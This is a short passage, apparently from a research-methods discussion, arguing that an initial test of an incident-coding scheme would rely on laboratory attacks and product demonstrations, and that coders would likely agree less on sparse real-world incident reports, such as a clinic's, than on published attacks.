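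A first test would have to rely mainly on laboratory attacks and product demonstrations, because so few incidents have been confirmed. Research papers usually describe what the attacker controls and how the data gets out, while a clinic's incident report might record only that a diagnosis turned up where it shouldn't have. Coders would therefore probably agree less often on real incidents than on published attacks.
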